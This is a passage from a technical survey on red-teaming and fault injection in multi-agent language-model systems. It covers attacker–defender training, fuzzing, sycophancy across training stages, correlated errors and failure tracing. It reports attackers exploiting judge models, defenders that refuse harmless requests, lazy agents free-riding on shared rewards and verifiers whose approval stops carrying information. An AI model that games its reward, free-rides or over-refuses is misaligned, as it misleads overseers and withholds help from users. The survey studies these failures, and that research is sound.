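| 8 | 0.67 / 92% | 0.77 / 38% | 0.79 / 58% |
| 12 | 0.63 / 85% | 0.61 / 58% | 0.63 / 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. In two of them, variety initially rose, so a short experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion.

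Part of the drop reflects longer attacks, because longer texts tend to have more similar number lists. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and all three confidence intervals extended above 0.75. Tava also decided to stop after seeing some of the results, which can make the intervals look more certain than they are. The experiment had no version with a fixed defender, so it cannot show whether training the two sides together causes the drop.

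Tava's measure of variety also misses differences in strategy. By that measure, the first and third runs lost about the same amount of variety. An automatic labelling program sorted the successful attacks into seven families. By the last session, one family made up 79% of successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other families had substantial shares.

Pan and colleagues reported the opposite, that attackers became more diverse during training. But they compared the attackers' prompts with the original pool, not with one another. An attacker that abandoned the pool and repeated one new trick would look diverse by that measure, so the two findings may be compatible.

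AlphaStar's league suggests training defenders against many opponents so that they can't prepare for just one. Zong and colleagues describe similar work in which a language model was trained against a varied population of attackers.

### Attackers that exploit the judge

The attacker learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including outputs rewarded by mistake. In the shop, a program can judge by comparing numbers, which leaves little to exploit, but judging whether a response is harmful usually takes another language model.

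Bullwinkel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each of the defender's responses from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the harmful request (*a*), how harmful it was (*c*) and how detailed it was (*d*). The attacker's main reward was

*a*(*c* + *d*) / 200

Multiplying by *a* gives an off-topic response a score of zero, however alarming it looks. The researchers also scored the attackers' prompts, giving zero if the attacker answered the harmful request itself instead of trying to get the defender to answer it. They describe this as a common failure in multi-turn attacks. Another rule gave the defender zero if it answered an English request in a non-Latin script, which might have confused the judge.

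The attacker can still earn half of the maximum reward for a harmless response, if it scores 10 for match, 0 for harm and 10 for detail. It is unclear how often this happened, since a harmless response would probably score lower for match.

Testing with a different judge from the one used in training gives some protection against results that depend on the training judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained with GPT-4.1's scores and tested with a separate classifier. Tava used one classifier for both, so some of the apparent success might come from attacks that suit that classifier. Tava acknowledges this possibility for the change in strategies. Wen and colleagues trained and mainly tested with the same safety model, but in an additional test with GPT-4o as the judge, MAGIC still lowered the success rate of five outside attack methods. The defender is therefore unlikely to have learned only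 how to satisfy its original judge.

### Defenders that refuse everything

A defender that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, like a verifier that rejects every count. The equilibrium proof in Wen and colleagues' paper does not rule out this outcome, because refusing is always safe. Wen and colleagues therefore penalise refusals of harmless requests as well as answers to harmful ones.

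Their comparison of training methods shows why measuring attack success alone can mislead.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests worded like attacks that it answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Adapting attacker (MAGIC) | 19.8% | 96.8% |

MAGIC ranks last among the trained models if they are judged only on attacks. But the model trained without an attacker refused half of the harmless requests that were worded like attacks, while answering 99.6% of those worded plainly. It had apparently learned to treat unusual wording as a sign of harm.

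To address the problem, Bullwinkel and colleagues made half of each of the defender's training batches harmless and rewarded helpful answers to that half. AgentSafeEvo's usefulness score has a similar purpose. If a task has both a legitimate and a malicious part, a defender that refuses all of it scores 0, while one that completes only the legitimate part scores 2. For the shop, the equivalent would be rewarding the verifier for releasing correct counts as well as for rejecting wrong ones.

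### Searching for new behaviour without an opponent

Fuzzing tests software with large numbers of varied inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing tracks which parts of a program have run and favours inputs that reach new parts. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to multi-agent systems. The method falls between fixed rules and a learned attack, because people designed the changes it makes, but feedback from earlier tests determines which changes it tries more often.

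FLARE first has a language model read the system's source code and write down what each agent should do, which tools it may use, in what orders the agents may speak, and when they should stop. It then runs tests, and between them it can change an agent's underlying model or the randomness of its output. It can also rearrange the agents in systems without a fixed speaking order. It does not change the user's task, because a different task could make the written expectations wrong.

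After each test, a language model compares the run with the list of possible behaviours and permitted speaking orders. If the test covered something new, FLARE becomes more likely to choose the same starting point and kind of change again. Finally, one agent searches the logs for departures from the expectations, and another checks its findings.

FLARE rewards new coverage, so its weakness differs from a trained attacker's. This reward removes the incentive to keep repeating a successful trick, but also the incentive to make a failure worse once the search has covered the behaviour. In the shop's chain, the only permitted order is planner, worker, verifier, so one normal run would cover every speaking order without testing whether the verifier can catch a wrong count.

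Hui and colleagues tested 16 small open-source applications built with the AutoGen framework and found 61 failures. Five were crashes, and the other 56 were specific to multi-agent systems. Of those 56, 25 involved an agent doing its task wrongly, 16 involved tools, 11 involved the system stopping too early or too late, and 4 involved agents speaking in the wrong order. In one application, an agent told to analyse property in Rome processed data for Milan. In another, which makes short videos, the last agent could never end the work because the settings did not allow any agent to speak twice in a row.

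Three older fuzzing tools found between two and six crashes each and none of the other failures. This is better evidence of FLARE's ability to recognise failures than of its search, because the older tools can detect only crashes and at least one of them covered almost as much of the individual agents' behaviour (90.1%, compared with about 91% for FLARE). FLARE's lead was larger for permitted speaking orders, where it covered 96.9% compared with 87.4%.

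The number of failures FLARE reports also depends on the model it runs on. With Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1, it reported 67 failures specific to multi-agent systems. Because FLARE changes the agents' models and settings, developers need to try to reproduce each failure with the original configuration to know whether users could encounter it.

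## How training shapes the way agents fail

A fault that barely affects one agent can seriously disrupt another. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions alone, then told them that four other models all preferred a particular wrong answer. On average, the models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers for the wrong one, but the rate for individual models ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. If the shop's developers tested the most resistant of these models as a verifier, their findings about wrong messages would not apply after they switched to the most compliant one.

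The 23 models differ in data, size, architecture and training, so this comparison can't show which difference matters. To find the effect of training, researchers have to compare models built from the same base.

Developers build these models in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then teaches it to respond to requests. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. Preference training follows, often using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose results a program can check, and some then train several agents as a team.

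### Shared data and shared mistakes

Companies pretrain their models on much of the same public text, so models from different companies may learn the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

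This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) discusses an older measure, error consistency, and proposes a new one, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Both correct for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does.

Suppose two verifiers answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 80 right. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, and they choose the same wrong option on 6 of those 10.

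| Measure | What counts as agreement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | The same wrong answer | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Error consistency | Both right or both wrong | (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) | 0.38 |
| CAPA | The same answer | (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) | 0.31 |

Two independent models with 80% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. CAPA assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, so they would choose the same answer on 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3% of questions. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

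Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same after controlling for company and architecture. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain much of this trend. Accurate models may mostly miss questions with a misleading option or an error in the answer key, where they would naturally agree, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

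On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Both effects are small compared with the 30-point gap between the observed rate and chance. Shared pretraining data may plausibly explain the rest, but these studies compared finished models, so they can't confirm it. The trend Goel and colleagues found was stronger in instruction-tuned models than in base models, so later training may also contribute.

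Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated such correlations into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. But some of the "errors" are defensible, because the right answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Models' errors also overlap when they have no options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors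 in rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 estimates worth 1.65 independent ones.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often every model fails at once, so Chen (2026) measured this directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

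The format of the questions also mattered. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, every model failed on the same 10. With options available, some model in a large group will probably guess correctly. The shop's agents write queries rather than choose from a list, so multiple-choice benchmarks may make a group of them look safer than it is.

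### What instruction tuning does to deference

A model that changes a correct answer because somebody suggests a wrong one is being sycophantic. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the origin of this behaviour in 13 model versions from 5 lineages, each with a base model and at least one version tuned from it.

They separated how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a suggestion moves it. The model's lead is

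log *p*(its own answer) − log *p*(the suggested answer)

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a lead of 2.1. A push of 1.5 leaves its answer unchanged. If the probabilities were 50% and 25%, the lead would be 0.7 and the same push would change the answer.

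Tuning multiplied the top answer's typical lead over the second-best answer by between 2 and 20. Tuned models therefore changed their answers less often than base models when a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, although in most lineages the claim shifted their preferences at least as much. The base models already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger. Across ten such comparisons in five lineages and four datasets, the base and tuned models ranked the two sources in the same order in 196 of 200 cases.

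When a user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers, but every tuned version gave up correct answers more often than its base did. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, tuned models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. A fault model for a tuned verifier should therefore specify whether a false claim arrives before or after its verdict.

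The effect of each tuning stage varies by model. Preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to yield to a bare objection, but made OLMo 2 more likely to. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 dropped a correct answer under pressure from a user. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and stayed about the same through the final stage of reinforcement learning.

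Blank and colleagues then repeated the preference training with responses from two other models, Qwen3-32B, which often yields to users, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which rarely does. The resulting OLMo model yielded 35% of the time when the larger model's responses were labelled as preferred, and 0.6% of the time when the labels were swapped. The starting model, requests and responses were identical, so the labels must have caused the difference.

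The original DPO data contained no examples of a model giving in to a false objection, and only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact. Developers who read the data would have had little chance of predicting this failure, and knowing only that a model had gone through DPO would not have helped them either.

Other kinds of deference may start before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested OLMo 3 on posts by people who had asked an online community whether they had behaved badly and been told that they had. The model sided with the poster 88.4% of the time after SFT and 90.6% after DPO, so preference training added little. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the components that carry a user's stated opinion in Llama 3.1 before and after tuning. The ten strongest in the tuned model had more than twice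 the effect they had in the base model. Picking the strongest components after tuning exaggerates the change, but the result is consistent with tuning amplifying something already present.

These controlled studies used claims from users and people they mentioned, not from other agents. Hussain and Nielbo used messages from other models but did not hold the base model fixed. Many experiments on teams have the same limitation. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents corrected 80% of errors when GPT-5-mini supplied the opinions and 93% when the weaker GPT-4.1-mini did. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found no relation between general capability and success at a cooperative task across eight commercial models. Training might explain either result, but commercial models also differ in size and data, as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 did in the Blind Trust comparison.

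### Reinforcement learning on outcomes and false confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes makes calibration worse. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model gets the same reward for a wrong answer whether it was certain or doubtful.

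The remedy in that paper is to reward accurate confidence as well. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability *p*, it states a confidence of *q*, and its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the squared error of *q*. Its expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. Training with this kind of reward improved calibration while keeping accuracy high.

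Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) also found that outcome rewards make models overconfident in wrong answers. They argue that updates that raise accuracy conflict with updates that improve calibration, and they train the two separately. The papers may be compatible, because two goals can share a best solution even if individual steps towards it conflict.

Overconfidence can also come from training stages before reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3, the lead that Yao and colleagues measured grew during SFT and DPO but did not change in the final reinforcement learning stage. A larger lead is not the same as worse calibration, but it shows that earlier stages can also make a model hold on to its mistakes.

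False confidence does the most harm in groups that adopt their most confident member's answer, since training may leave every member equally certain. Researchers who inject faults to imitate an overconfident worker's mistakes should therefore word them confidently. If a message falsely reports 30 returned orders but sounds hesitant, other agents are more likely to check it than if it sounded certain.

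### Agents trained together

Agents that share a reward can succeed without all of them contributing. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and monitors and another does the reasoning. They estimated each agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model and measuring how much the prediction of the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. After training, the reasoning agent had much less, and it often returned a blank message or copied the planner.

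The system scored 75.0% on 500 mathematics problems before training and 74.4% after it. The difference of three problems could easily be chance, but training brought no visible gain. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, and a revised training method raised it to 78.4%.

Zhang and colleagues trace agents' laziness partly to a term in the training formula that divides a run's advantage by its number of turns. If two successful runs both have an advantage of 1, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn run and 1/4 in a four-turn run. Training therefore reinforces the choices in the short run more strongly, and lazy runs tend to be short. They also say that short runs receive a smaller penalty when they fail. But their inequality implies that the penalty per turn is larger, since an advantage of −1 becomes −1/2 in a two-turn run and −1/4 in a four-turn run.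 The bias therefore favours laziness only when enough lazy runs succeed.

Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. Another likely cause is that the lazy agent gets as much credit as its partner. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes this free-riding and other ways teams exploit their rewards. A coordinating agent may start helpers that do nothing useful to collect a bonus for parallel work. A verifier from the same model family as the agents it judges may drift with them until its approval carries no information.

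Team training can make agents depend on their partners. In *MADA-RL* (2026), agents trained to debate lost 5.2 points when they worked alone, more than the comparison models lost. Crashing one member of such a team would therefore do more harm than crashing one member of a team without joint training.

Agents that train together may also develop private conventions. For example, a planner and worker could come to use "recent" to mean orders placed since the start of the month, which would cause no trouble until someone replaced the worker. Researchers test for this by comparing how agents perform with the partners they trained with (self-play) and with unfamiliar ones (cross-play). The cleanest version of cross-play pairs agents trained by the same method from different random starting points. According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), agents that train only with copies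 of themselves settle on arbitrary conventions that fail with new partners, and existing methods struggle to coordinate agents from separate runs of the same method in games such as Overcooked V2. This evidence comes mainly from agents that don't use language models.

### Does mixing models help?

If models from one family share mistakes, developers might choose a verifier from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show what this can achieve. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that each of two models accepts a false claim, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Both accept it with probability

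*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In one test, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. The table applies these correlations to a verifier that accepts 25% of false counts and a second verifier with an invented error rate.

| Second verifier | Accepts false counts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 25% | 0.36 | 13.0% |
| Other family, equally good | 25% | 0.26 | 11.1% |
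| Other family, weaker | 35% | 0.26 | 14.1% |

If the second verifier is ten points weaker, the loss outweighs the benefit of the lower correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found little overall benefit from pairing models of different families. They used classifiers that infer a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, 9.8% of false claims were accepted by both models when the pair came from the same family, and 8.9% when it came from different families. With another type, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%.

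Models from different families don't necessarily make different mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from the Gemma family shared as many errors with a Qwen judge as other auditors did. The largest improvement over that judge, 10 points, came from combining two Qwen models of different sizes, whose errors overlapped least with the judge's. The paper compares only six arrangements, but the results suggest choosing models by their measured errors.

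Chen's results show more directly how weaker members can reduce a group's accuracy. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points less on easier ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. These comparisons set a high standard for voting, because developers may not know beforehand which model will be best.

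When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, a vote among them beat a vote among the same number of answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. On mathematics problems, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

Letting the agents talk before they vote can remove this advantage. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups, each made up of three copies of the same model. One group debated, while the agents in the other reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. In longer debates, the three agents together provided little more than one independent opinion. Agents built on different models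 might stay more independent, but developers can avoid the problem by collecting votes before the agents read each other's answers.

Agents that have to cooperate through messages can also misunderstand each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tests this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off as a free signal, or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Showing the animal guarantees a net gain of 5 points, so if Bob always guesses, using the light is better only if Alice is more than 75% sure that he will read it as she intends.

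Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" to mean the cat, while GPT-5.2 read "on" as the dog, and each called its own convention natural. Gemini did well with a copy of itself, but mixed pairs generally scored well below the guaranteed 5 points. The models had only read the rules of the game, so joint training did not cause the mismatch. Giving both agents the same written principles for cooperation led them to choose the safe option consistently.

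Agents can vote without shared conventions, so Chen's figures don't include the harm from misunderstandings. A second opinion also has no benefit in the game. In the shop, mixing models is most promising when the verifier's model is about as accurate as the worker's and the verifier checks the database itself. The developers can limit misunderstandings by replacing phrases such as "March returns" with separate fields for the order date and the return date.

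### An experiment that would isolate the effect of training

To learn how training changes failures, researchers could train several versions of one model and inject the same faults into each. Blank and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels comes close, but it tested conversations with a user, not a team of agents. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 741 model versions from 30 lineages, including models trained differently from the same base, but it too studies pressure on a single model.

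All versions should start from the same model after brief supervised fine-tuning, because base models often can't follow the format that a role requires. OLMo 2's base model, for example, stopped giving usable answers in the second turn of Yao and colleagues' conversations.

| Version | Further training | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The starting point |
| B | Imitating a set of good responses | The effect of more examples, compared with A |
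| C | Preferring those responses to worse ones | The effect of learning from contrasts, compared with B |
| D | As C, with the labels swapped | The effect of which responses are preferred, compared with C |
| E | Reinforcement learning on correct answers, working alone | The effect of outcome rewards, compared with A |
| F | The same tasks and reward, working in a team | The effect of training with partners, compared with E |

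Each version needs several training runs from different random starting points, because a chance result from a single run could look like an effect of the method. B to F should also get similar amounts of training.

In the first part, every version would serve as the shop's verifier and receive recorded messages from the planner and worker. The researchers could give all of them the same faults, such as a list cut from 42 orders to 30, a wrong count that other agents endorse, or an objection to a correct verdict. They should also include objections to wrong verdicts, because a test with only false objections would count a defence as an improvement even if it made models reject valid corrections. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, the strongest published defence made models keep 7.9 points more of their correct answers under pressure, but made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction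 when they were wrong.

Recorded messages can't reveal laziness or private conventions, so the second part would use live teammates. Version F would work with the teammates it trained with, with teammates from another training run, and with one teammate missing. Each arrangement would also need repeated runs without a fault, because a new teammate may by itself lower the team's score.

The versions will differ in accuracy, so the researchers should compare the damage on questions that every version reliably answers correctly without a fault. If training changes how much harm the faults do but not their order of severity, developers could adjust an existing fault model to a newly trained agent with a few tests. If the order changes, so that truncated lists do the most harm to version A and false objections do the most harm to version C, developers would have to measure each fault again after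 every major change in training.

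## Checking injected faults against real ones

Developers can check injected faults against real ones in four ways, which often give different answers.

| Test | Question | How the shop's developers could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds | Do the injected faults include the types that occur in use? | They inject truncated lists, but the worker also misreads dates |
| Frequencies | Does each type make up a realistic share? | Half of the injected faults are timeouts, which make up 2% of real ones |
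| Consequences | Does an injected fault do as much harm, and get noticed as often, as a real one of the same type? | The verifier notices an inserted "30" beside 42 rows, but not a wrong count that matches its rows |
| Conclusions | Do injected and real faults favour the same system? | Verifier A catches more injected faults, but verifier B catches more of the worker's own |

Developers choosing between two verifiers need injected faults that rank the verifiers in the same order as real faults would. To estimate how many users will get a wrong answer next month, they also need the faults to have realistic frequencies and consequences. Developers looking for unknown weaknesses can largely ignore frequency, since a rare fault may still be worth fixing.

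### Lessons from software testing

Software engineers have made injected bugs more realistic by studying bugs that programmers had already fixed. *Emulation of Software Faults* (Durães and Madeira, 2006) examined a large collection of such bugs and found that many fell into a few precise types. Often the programmer had left something out, such as a check on a value. Durães and Madeira turned the common types into fault operators, rules that introduce each type of bug at a suitable place in a working program.

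Mutation testing uses simpler operators, which make one small change to a copy of a program, such as replacing ">" with "≥". The changed copy is called a mutant. Engineers judge a set of tests by the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. This measure is useful only if sets that catch more mutants also catch more real bugs.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Test suites that caught more mutants were more likely to catch the real bug, even after the researchers controlled for code coverage. For 73% of the bugs, tests that exposed the bug also caught mutants that the other tests missed. Better mutation operators might have covered another 10%. The researchers found no suitable operator for the remaining 17%, which included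 bugs whose fixes required changing the algorithm.

Mutants can correctly show which tests are better without including every kind of real bug. This may not hold for agents. A wrong line in an ordinary program usually gives the same result every time it runs on the same input, but an agent's mistake depends on everything in its context, and other agents react to how the mistake is worded.

### The same ranking from different faults

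*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) compares injected and real faults for single agents that diagnose data pipelines, in which tables and queries feed one another. The faults are in the data or the queries, not in the agent. In one example, a company's dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table further up the pipeline uses the previous day's exchange rates. No error message appears, and the agent has to find the faulty table.

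The researchers created the injected cases by damaging a working pipeline and running it again to produce a symptom. They took the real incidents from public records of software changes, keeping only those where the problem appeared before the fix and disappeared after it. The first comparison used 258 runs on injected faults and 60 on real ones (three models each tried ten incidents twice). The second used newer models and 40 incidents. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent named the right cause.

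| Comparison | Model | Injected faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

In both comparisons, the models ranked in the same order under injected faults as under real ones. This is weak evidence that injected faults lead to the right conclusions. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and the models in the first comparison differ so much in ability that almost any sensible test would rank them in this order.

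The differences between models were not the same size on real incidents as on injected faults. GPT-5.6 Sol led DeepSeek by 27 percentage points on injected faults and by 92 on real incidents. DeepSeek's success rate was 41% on injected faults, but it solved only 2 of 40 real incidents, so a company that accepted the 41% rate in return for a cheaper model would have been badly misled. Some of the discrepancy may come from the databases, because the injected faults in the second comparison covered a wider range of them than the real incidents did.

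To compare the kinds of fault, Kwok and colleagues used the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of injected faults of type *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of real ones. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no type in common. It was 1 in the first comparison. Almost all the real incidents involved logic that did not match what the user had asked for, and none of the injected faults were in that family.

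The symptoms differed too, with a distance of 0.67. The real incidents mostly produced wrong results without an error message, whereas many injected faults raised an explicit error. This difference affects what the benchmark measures. In the main test, agents gave 75 correct answers after inspecting less than half of the relevant evidence, and all 75 were for faults that raised an error. The text of the error may have given the answer away.

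The mix of faults can also change which model looks better, even if every fault is realistic. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly traced 85% of cases with duplicated records, compared with 23% for GLM-5.2. When the fault was a missing rule against duplicates, Claude traced 50% and GLM 100%. In a test with only these two fault types, Claude would score higher only if duplicated records made up more than about 45% of the cases. The scores for the missing rule are all multiples of one sixth, so they may come from only six runs per model, but a larger sample could produce a similar reversal.

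### Why matching the text of an error was not enough

Kwok and colleagues compared broad families of fault, while Wu and colleagues checked individual mistakes much more closely in the experiment that tried to teach small models to correct themselves. Their multiplication rules could exactly reproduce 95% of Qwen2.5's own mistakes and 96% of Llama 3.2's, nearly as high a share as for Gemma 3.

The frequencies were also fairly realistic. For 70% of Qwen2.5's mistakes, the rules had more than a 15% chance of producing exactly the same wrong step. That is high, because a step with several digits can go wrong in thousands of ways.

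Even so, models trained on injected mistakes were worse at noticing natural ones, which came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Injected mistakes noticed | Natural mistakes noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The Sudoku result is the most striking, but the multiplication results are better evidence that a close match is not enough. In the 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, the injected mistakes were illegal moves or moves that the numbers on the board did not yet force. Wu and colleagues measured how well the rules covered the model's own mistakes for multiplication but not for Sudoku, where the rules may have missed many of them.

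Noticing a mistake was also easier than fixing it. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the injected multiplication mistakes and 40% of the natural ones.

A likely explanation is that the rules matched the mistakes but not the situations in which models make them. The probability of finding a particular mistake in a particular context is

*P*(context, mistake) = *P*(context) × *P*(mistake | context)

where the last term is the probability of that mistake once something has gone wrong in that context. The multiplication rules approximated this term well. But at the random points where they placed mistakes, the model would usually have done the step correctly. If it repeats the calculation there, it gets a different answer and can see that something is wrong. A natural mistake occurs where a very similar model has already gone wrong, so repeating the calculation may produce the same wrong answer.

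Qwen2.5's behaviour fits this explanation. When it failed to correct a natural multiplication mistake, it repeated the original wrong step a quarter of the time. However, Wu and colleagues leave the cause open, and found that more complex ways of choosing where to place the mistakes did not help.

The shop's developers could make the same error by changing counts only on questions that the worker answers correctly. Suppose the worker's real mistakes mostly occur when a user writes "came back", which could mean that a customer returned an order or a courier failed to deliver it. A verifier running on the same model may misread those questions in the same way. Inserting "30" into answers to clear questions does not test whether the verifier shares the worker's misreading, even if 30 is the number the worker would have given by mistake.

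Wu and colleagues also tried asking language models to write more natural mistakes. In these early attempts, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or produced an implausible one.

### Training models to trace failures

Another way to test injected faults is to train a model on them and see whether it can diagnose natural failures. Given the record of a failed run, the model identifies the agent and step responsible. If it learns only the peculiarities of injected faults, it should do much worse on natural failures.

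*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides Who&When, the usual test set of natural failures. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems on questions that require agents to search the web, read files and combine what they find. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

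For each run, three experts marked the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Among the original automated methods, the best at identifying the agent that made the mistake was right 53.5% of the time, and the best at identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time.

#### AgenTracer

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created about 2,500 labelled failures in two ways. One was to have the model DeepSeek-R1 propose specific damage to one step of a successful run, such as making a function return nothing. They then reran the rest of the task and kept the run if it failed.

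AgenTracer also used runs that had failed naturally. It gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct answer and had it propose a correction to each step in turn, and the system continued from the corrected step. The fault was the first step whose correction made the run succeed. The Who&When experts used the same definition, but AgenTracer tests each correction by running it.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on these failures by reinforcement learning. An answer in the right format earned half a point for the correct agent and up to half a point for the step:

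½ exp(−(*t̂* − *t*)² / 2)

Here *t̂* is the step the model names and *t* is the true one. A model that is off by one step gets 61% of the points for the step, and one that is off by two gets 14%. This partial credit helps training because exact answers are rare at first.

The table gives accuracy on Who&When when the models were not given the correct answer to the original question. In each cell, the first number is agent-level accuracy and the second is step-level accuracy.

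| Model | Magentic-One (58 runs) | Generated systems (126 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 39.5% / 3.5% | 60.3% / 5.6% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% / 20.7% | 63.7% / 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% / 19.0% | 51.1% / 38.8% |

Training helped Qwen3-8B find the right step in about 50 more of the 184 runs. AgenTracer has a less clear advantage over the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. It found the right step in one more Magentic-One run than Claude, but in slightly fewer runs of the generated systems.

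This improvement can't be credited to the injected faults alone, because the training data also included natural failures. The researchers did not train separate versions on each kind. Doing so would show whether injected failures are useful by themselves, or whether most of the improvement came from the natural ones.

#### Aegis

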